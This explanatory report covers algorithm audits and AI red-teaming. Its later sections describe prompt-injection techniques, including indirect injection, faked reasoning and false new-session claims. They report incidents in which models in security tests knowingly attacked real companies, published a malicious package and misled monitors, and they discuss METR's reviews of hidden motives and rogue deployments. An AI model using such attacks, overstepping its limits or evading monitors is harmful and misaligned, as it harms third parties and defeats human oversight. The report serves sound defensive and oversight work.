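Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants.

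The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these, so two companies using the same software could reach different answers. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or has hidden a bad result. The study uses its title as the term for this uncertainty.

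Employers also had good reason not to publish their results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The few who published therefore probably had better results than the rest. In the early reports, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

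Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who had little way of knowing that a tool had assessed them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by New York State's comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

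DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help the agency build cases. DCWP's biggest success so far, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about workers' pay.

The federal government is moving the other way. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the EEOC plans to withdraw much of the 1978 guidance on job selection. This probably includes the part on identifying adverse impact. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) explains that the agency is also close to abolishing the annual form on which employers report the race and sex of their workers.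 New York's rule takes its categories from that form. The city can keep its formula, but without the form employers may collect less of the data auditors need.

Employers with a poor ratio still face legal risk in New York. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that a state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even without intent. The law gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but also more reason to avoid publishing evidence of its bias.

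### The Dutch student-grant algorithm

European auditors often have no data on ethnicity, because privacy law restricts its collection. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, tried a workaround on a system that had already caused a scandal.

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, looked for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. A simple set of rules gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, and staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. The rules did not use ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background tended to get higher scores because they were more likely to attend vocational colleges and live near their parents. The agency scored more than 350,000 students before anyone established this.

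Algorithm Audit's original study used grouped figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without those figures. Their method has four steps:

1. Put all students in one group, and record each student's three characteristics and whether the rules labelled them "high risk".
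2. Find the group in which that label varies most, and split it in two so that students with similar characteristics stay together.
3. Repeat until any further split would make a group too small.
4. Use data held back from the first three steps to check that the groups really differ, with a correction for making several comparisons.

They applied it to 214,599 students from 2014 and got three groups. They used the official figures only afterwards, to estimate who was in each group.

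| Group | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly far from parents, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method found the students whom the agency had treated worst. But it was bound to find something similar, because the rules deliberately gave higher scores to vocational students and those living close to home. It could not show that many students in the group had migrant parents, so an auditor would have to learn that from another source. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the method as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

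They also compared only how often the rules labelled students high risk, not how often the label was right. The agency knew the truth only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed. Comparing labels is still reasonable because an undeserved investigation is a harm.

In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced €61 million in compensation. The algorithm was only a short set of rules, which a buyer might not consider AI. The head of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that discriminatory rules like these are "around every corner" in government.

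### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), the most influential audit done without a company's consent, needed little more than photographs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a picture of their face. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type with a dermatologist's help. They then submitted every picture to all three programs and counted the mistakes.

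The overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but the rates differed hugely between groups. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about 15 months later and added two companies.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
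| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the original study had released new versions that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos did much worse than Microsoft and Face++, which suggests that public naming helped bring about the improvement. The comparison does not prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too. Companies could also have tuned their programs to this set of photographs.

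Even with a lower error rate, such a program may be wrong to use. Software that recognises everyone's face equally well can still help a government track protesters. In 2022, Microsoft decided to withdraw its gender-guessing feature altogether.

### Chatbots and people at risk

Auditors of general chatbots rarely have records of what happened to users, because the company holds the conversations and has good privacy reasons not to share them. Outside testers therefore pose as vulnerable people, which makes their work more like a catastrophic-risk evaluation than a hiring audit.

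A team led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), 13 clinicians rated 30 questions by how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest-risk category, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. At the risk levels in between, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish riskier questions from safer ones.

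The design's strengths are that clinicians set the criterion beforehand and that repeating the questions captured chance variation. But a direct answer is not always harmful, and a refusal may leave a distressed person without help. Each test was also a single question, while a real crisis may develop over weeks of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

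The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for risks to children in *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of its 1,200 answers harmful.

That result shows that harmful answers were easy to get, but the researchers had written the prompts to probe for danger, so it does not mean that half of what teenagers saw was harmful. The 1,200 answers also came from only 60 prompts. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but not how the model would answer other questions. The repeated prompts were sent through the developer API, so the figure may not reflect any extra protections in the consumer app.

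Both studies describe models from 2025 that the companies have since replaced. Their question sets are still useful if testers run them on each new model, as Raji and Buolamwini did with the photographs. Testers should keep some questions private, because a company can otherwise fix its model's answers to the published questions without fixing its answers to similar ones.

### Audits as cover

A company can commission a narrow audit and advertise it as a general clearance, which critics call "audit-washing". HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired ORCAA for an audit and announced in 2021 that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution disputed this in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), writing that the audit covered one specific use and did not examine the features that had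 drawn the most criticism, including facial analysis.

New York's law produced similar claims. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that claimed its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another problem was that one auditor passed tools for which most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

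In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the first broad survey of the field, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warned that a claim to have audited a product was hard to verify, because there was no shared definition of an audit and no widely used standard. They had identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten leading figures. They recommended requiring independent audits against clear standards, notifying the people affected, publishing the main findings, involving those most likely to be harmed, and possibly accrediting auditors.

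New York City had already written the first three into law, at least in part. Its experience suggests that these measures achieve little when employers decide whether the law covers them and don't have to act on the results. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to observe.

Birhane and colleagues compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics and consultants, and found that only some had led to any accountability. The audits of facial analysis and Dutch student grants both named a system and a specific group it treated worse. They also reached people who had the power to respond and a reason to do so. Microsoft had customers to reassure, and the Dutch government could pay compensation. Two successes are too few to establish a general rule, especially since press coverage and public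 anger contributed to both.

Someone commissioning an audit can at least specify in the contract how to respond to its findings. For the tool with a ratio of 0.75, the employer could agree to stop using it within 30 days for any job where the gap remains when the auditor analyses each job separately. The employer could also agree to pay for a repeat audit on new applicants six months after any repair.

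## Attacking the safeguards: how red-teaming firms work and how they differ

A client who hires a red-teaming firm usually wants to fix whatever it finds, so the job includes repairs and a retest from the start. For example, an online shop might have an AI agent that answers customers in a chat window, reads incoming emails and issues refunds of up to $500. The owner wants to know whether a stranger could make the agent pay out money or reveal someone's address.

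### From the rules to the retest

The shop and the firm first agree on rules. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what security teams usually specify: the targets, the systems that are off limits, the testers' login details, the conditions for stopping, what testers should do if they find real customers' data, and how long to keep the evidence. The shop might supply a copy of its agent with invented customers and forbid any attack on its payment company.

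They then decide who the attacker is supposed to be. It might be a dishonest customer writing to the agent in the chat window, or someone who plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read while doing another job ("indirect prompt injection"). They also decide what the attacker knows, since someone who knows how the agent issues refunds will get further than someone who has to guess.

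During the attack, human testers look for approaches that work, and software tries many variations on them. Common attacks include text disguised as the operator's instructions, text that imitates the model's own reasoning so that a request seems already approved, and false claims that a new session with different rules has begun.

The firm rates each finding by how much damage it would do and how easily an attacker could cause it. An attack that makes the agent reveal a stranger's address in one attempt out of 200 is much more serious than one that makes it swear in 40% of attempts, because an attacker can keep trying.

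To fix the second problem, the shop could add a filter for hidden instructions, ask the developer to train the model further, or stop the agent from accessing addresses at all. The last option is the most dependable because it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

In the retest, the firm repeats the successful attacks and adds new versions, since a filter may catch only the original wording. The firm also needs to make enough attempts to tell whether the repair worked. If an attack worked one time in five before the repair and fails 20 times in a row afterwards, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The shop should also check that the filter still lets honest customers' emails through. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of 10,000 emails a day would stop 200 of them.

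### Gray Swan sells attack and defence

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, and Zico Kolter, its chief scientist. In a May press release, Gray Swan (2026) described three products. Arena is a website where people compete to attack AI models. Shade is an AI agent that automatically attacks a client's system before release and whenever the client changes its software. Cygnal monitors a system in use and blocks behaviour that breaks the client's rules.

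Gray Swan uses the attacks from Arena to train the models behind both Shade and Cygnal. The press release put the number of people on Arena at more than 15,000, and *Research-First AI Security*, a page on Gray Swan's website, puts it at over 23,000.

Gray Swan had more than 20 customers in May, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and said that 11 recent system cards cited its work. It raised $40 million that month from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Snowflake, a data company that builds Gray Swan's protection into its own platform, also invested through its venture arm.

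A firm that sells both tests and protection profits from alarming results. In Gray Swan's case, a bad report from Shade, its testing product, gives the client a reason to buy Cygnal, its protection product. This is less of a problem than for an evaluator, since the client can rerun the attack and see whether it works. Gray Swan's claims about Cygnal are harder to check. It says in the press release that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than its competitors, but gives no figures. A client who buys Cygnal should have a different firm attack it.

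Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. That tie matters mainly when OpenAI publishes Gray Swan's results as evidence that a model is safe, rather than when it hires Gray Swan to find flaws for its own engineers.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI sponsored it together with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 scenarios the organisers wrote, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules and a forbidden result. In one, the agent could look up the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. In another, the attacker had to make a sales agent charge $350 for a vial of insulin when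 the legal limit was $35.

The participants did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, some awarded for being first or fastest. An AI system judged each submission, and human experts were available to decide appeals.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Attackers got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones, so the owner of the online shop should probably worry more about the emails its agent reads than about what people type into the chat window.

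The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt was enough to produce between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had produced nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to someone with a good collection of attacks rather than to a beginner.

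Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its resistance to attack did not improve as much.

Gray Swan held another competition for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

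### What a run of failed attacks proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, that chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0099. A firm that has failed 300 times in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit.

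Even a 1% rate would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of success, and the best rate in the 2026 competition also looks much worse over many attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

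If the shop wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the firm would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row. An automated attacker can make that many fairly cheaply, but a team of people probably cannot.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, which would reveal little about other ideas. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. An average success rate can also overstate the risk from repeated attempts. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, the average is 1%, but someone attacking one of the other 99 would fail however often they tried. A useful report therefore gives the results for each scenario and states how many kinds of attack the testers used.

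The damage one successful attack can do also matters. If the shop's agent can refund at most $500, and the shop locks an account after five suspicious messages, the shop can accept a success rate that would be intolerable for an agent that controls a company's bank account.

### Why success rates from different firms cannot be compared

The "attack success rate" is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden result, but firms disagree about what counts as an attempt. Both Gray Swan competitions give two very different rates for the same successes:

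| Competition | Successful attacks | Share of all attempts | Share by another count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | more than 62,000 | 3.4% | 12.7% of user sessions |
| 2026 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack, read the agent's answer, and submit only attempts that seemed to have worked. Counting only submissions therefore leaves out many of the failures, and gives a success rate of 12.8% rather than the 3.2% for all attempts. Both figures are accurate, so a firm could quote the higher one to impress a client with its attackers, or a developer the lower one to defend its model.

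The mix of attacks makes a similar difference. Suppose two firms test the same agent, and 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect ones succeed, the averages from 2025. A firm that uses 90% direct attacks will report a success rate of about 8%, while one that uses 90% indirect attacks will report about 25%.

Other choices also affect the rate:

- **What the attacker knows.** Participants in 2026 could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks made in a single step, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.
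- **What counts as success.** An AI judge scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on points such as concealment, and an attack had to score above 7. A lower threshold would have produced more successes.
- **How the model is set up.** The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **When the model joins.** OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 competition late, which may have inflated its rate. By then the participants had had weeks of practice.

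Comparisons within one competition are fairer, because the models face many of the same people and tasks. But developers helped write the 2026 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among those involved, but not Google. Anthropic's model did best and Google's did worst. Favouritism probably doesn't explain this, because Anthropic's models were also the most resistant in 2025, when Google DeepMind was a sponsor. A buyer comparing two products should still have one firm attack both under the same rules.

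### Red-teaming firms and evaluation organisations compared

The two kinds of work use many of the same skills but have different purposes.

| | Red-teaming firm | Evaluation organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone make this system break its rules, and how? | What can this model do, what does it tend to do, and how dangerous is that? |
| Client | The company that builds or uses the product | A developer or government, often with the public as a further audience |
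| Measure of success | A working attack that the client can fix | A measurement or conclusion that other people can rely on |
| Treatment of findings | The client repairs the flaw, and the firm may use the attack to improve its products | The developer or a regulator weighs them in a decision about risk |
| Publication | Usually none, or a summary the client chooses | Often a report or a passage in a system card, after redaction |
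| Payment | Fees from the client, and sometimes prizes for successful attacks | Donations, public money, or fees that should not depend on the result |

Paying people for each successful attack makes sense in red teaming because it encourages them to keep looking for flaws. The same bonus would bias an evaluator, who should be as willing to report that a model is harmless as that it is dangerous.

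OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its account of external testing. It describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards, or add evidence about them. It says red teaming is meant to "granularly stress test safeguards" and supply data for building new evaluations. On that definition, a red-teaming report that lists few flaws doesn't show that the safeguards are sound, since the client may have paid for only three days of testing.

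Evaluation and red-teaming are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who claims that a safeguard works needs evidence that skilled people have attacked it and failed. OpenAI lists a report by Irregular, a commercial security firm, among its published third-party assessments. Gray Swan's results also appear in system cards, where readers may take them as an independent judgement.

Gray Swan also publishes more than most red-teaming firms would. It released the software from the 2026 competition so that others could test their own attacks, but it published only 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 targeted Alibaba's Qwen model, and none worked on the closed models. Each developer in the competition received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Gray Swan offers to test models on request against a selection of 2,679 attacks.

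### When a bigger company buys the testers

Large security companies have bought several specialists in attacking and protecting AI. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for testing AI applications.

A takeover can improve security by giving a small firm money, computing power and thousands of customers who already buy security from the new owner. If OpenAI builds Promptfoo's tests into the software its customers use to create agents, many companies that would never have hired a red team will at least run basic attacks on their products before release.

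A red-teaming firm's owner may have an interest in the firm's results, since a security company wants to sell its own filters and a developer wants its models to look good. Promptfoo's users also test models made by OpenAI's rivals, which may not want software owned by OpenAI to record their weaknesses. Each time a developer buys a firm, there is one fewer that could assess that developer from outside. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, Promptfoo would not qualify as an independent embedded evaluator, because a frontier AI company owns it.

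The benefits seem greater for a company that only wants to find the flaws in its own product. Open-source software also limits the damage, since anyone can inspect the tests and continue from an older version if OpenAI weakens them. But a customer who wants to know whether OpenAI's model is safer than a competitor's should not rely on a tool that OpenAI owns.

### How models in Irregular's tests attacked real companies

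Irregular has about 45 employees and raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* Developers hire Irregular to measure how well an unreleased model can hack when the filters that normally block such work are switched off. In one common exercise, called "capture the flag", the model must break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information.

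In 2026 some of these exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations. Anthropic discovered its cases in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in a separate incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 runs:

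- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its simulated target, an invented company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took login details and got into a database. It recognised each time that the system was real, but carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen login details to get further into its systems.
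- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as its fictional target and used login details it found there. In September, Google reported a similar case, in which Gemini accessed three real companies during a security test (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*).

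The incidents were rare, which made them hard to catch. Anthropic's original search found six bad runs, about one in 23,500. Someone who read 5,000 of the records at random would have had only a 19% chance of seeing at least one. The usual security alarms didn't help much either, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker.

### Who accepted the blame

Irregular accepted responsibility for the setup. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to the firm's controls on internet access, and the shared name to "human oversight" in its background check. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

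Irregular was less open about the scale. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company published no total and declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular also traced the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin", according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

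Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It acknowledged that either side might have prevented the incidents by checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. It promised to handle the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

In July Anthropic also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that they had no internet access and said they believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about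 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Irregular had argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, since most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is fair about the models' hacking ability, but Anthropic's later experiments contradict it where their behaviour is concerned. The open internet connection was still the more basic failure. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping tested models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

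The legal consequences are unsettled. Irregular and the three developers did not answer when Martin asked whether the victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

### What changed in the tests

Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way of containing them, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. The company says people will read many more of the records and an internal team will challenge its assumptions about security. It also says it will need to keep checking its invented names because new websites appear constantly. It has promised a paper on good practice.

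Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking testers to commit to new practices, which it sets out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- Run each test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, so that people can repair the weak points.
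- Make sure that the task is solvable.
- State which targets and actions are allowed. Write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop it if it goes outside the limits.

The rule about solvable tasks could require Irregular to change how it tests models. The Indian Express reports that the firm sometimes gave models an impossible task and scored the techniques they tried. A model that cannot reach its intended target may look for other targets, as Opus 4.7 and the research model both did.

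Monitoring a model's reasoning is not enough on its own. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incident records, the ones that read the reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's arguments that nothing was real misled them. Such arguments cannot affect a rule that stops the test whenever data leaves the sealed environment.

Some tests need internet access because real attackers have it, and a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. UK AISI had deliberately given agents access in its tests, and some of the agents acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

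The American government also responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written jointly by NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity. The document's ten voluntary practices cover the whole course of an incident, from preparation to telling the affected parties, the government and the public.

A buyer can put some of this into a contract. SC Media recommends asking whether the tester could find out, months later, if a faulty setup had affected the client's tests. To do that, the tester needs a record of which version of the environment each run used, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed afterwards. With these records, if the tester discovers in June that a connection has been open since January, it can give each client a list of the affected runs within hours, and the client can warn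 anyone its model may have attacked.

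## Assessing the company and investigating incidents

Developers usually use a new model internally before selling it, and some models never reach the public. A test timed to the public release therefore happens after internal use has begun, or not at all for models that stay internal. METR made this argument in January 2025 and has since shifted much of its effort from evaluating individual models to assessing the companies that run them.

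Internal use has grown quickly since then. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% is the share of Anthropic's measured research and development in which Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it. In February the share was below 1%. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October, and the company had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

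The danger from an AI agent inside a company depends on what the model can do, which systems the company lets it use, who watches it, and how managers respond to alarms. The same model could be fairly safe at a company that checks every action in advance, and dangerous at one that gives it administrator passwords and reads the logs once a month. An assessor has to read internal documents and talk to staff to find out how a company manages its agents.

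### Reviewing a developer's own risk report

The least intrusive way to assess a company is to check what it has written about itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, including poisoning the training data of future models and distorting decisions inside a government.

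METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR staff read the unredacted report, a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of raw test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its argument depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Another was that training had not punished the model for writing down bad intentions, since that might teach it to stop writing them down.

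METR then graded the main claims separately for reasoning and evidence:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agrees |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agrees |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agrees |
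| Its contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agrees |

A "non-critical issue" is a significant flaw that does not invalidate the main conclusion. METR also had a grade for flaws serious enough to make it reject the conclusion, but did not use that grade.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that a model could hardly conceal a bad motive without first planning to in its written reasoning, where people would probably notice. METR thought a model might not need a plan, because it might habitually not mention such motives, either naturally or because training had rewarded it. For similar reasons, METR doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Opus 4 had recognised its alignment tests. METR still thought serious trouble unlikely, largely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, a reason that weakens as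 models become more capable.

Anthropic revised parts of the report in response to METR's questions. It had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Between an earlier draft of METR's review and the final one, the number of significant objections fell from six to three and the number of minor objections from 17 to nine. METR judged the redactions in the public version small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the material it had removed.

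The review relied heavily on Anthropic's honesty. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models. To catch any misstatement, it also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, but it managed only one such interview before publishing. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. The correction about training pressure was made because Anthropic's staff looked again and reported what they found, which a developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have withheld.

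In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, after again reading an unredacted version. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published reviews of both the February and March versions. Readers could see METR's original objections and which ones remained.

METR's next review, in May, was much harsher. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. The report cited a survey of Anthropic's staff, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research by METR had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do the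 whole job.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the relevant fields. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The October and May reviews both end with METR agreeing, so someone who read only the last lines would miss that it rejected the argument in May.

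Much of the evidence for the February report was never public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests, monitoring data and the survey itself among the unpublished evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Four companies in one report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time to find out whether the AI agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself, whereas a reviewer of a risk report starts from the developer's argument.

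The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing. METR added its own tests and public sources, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

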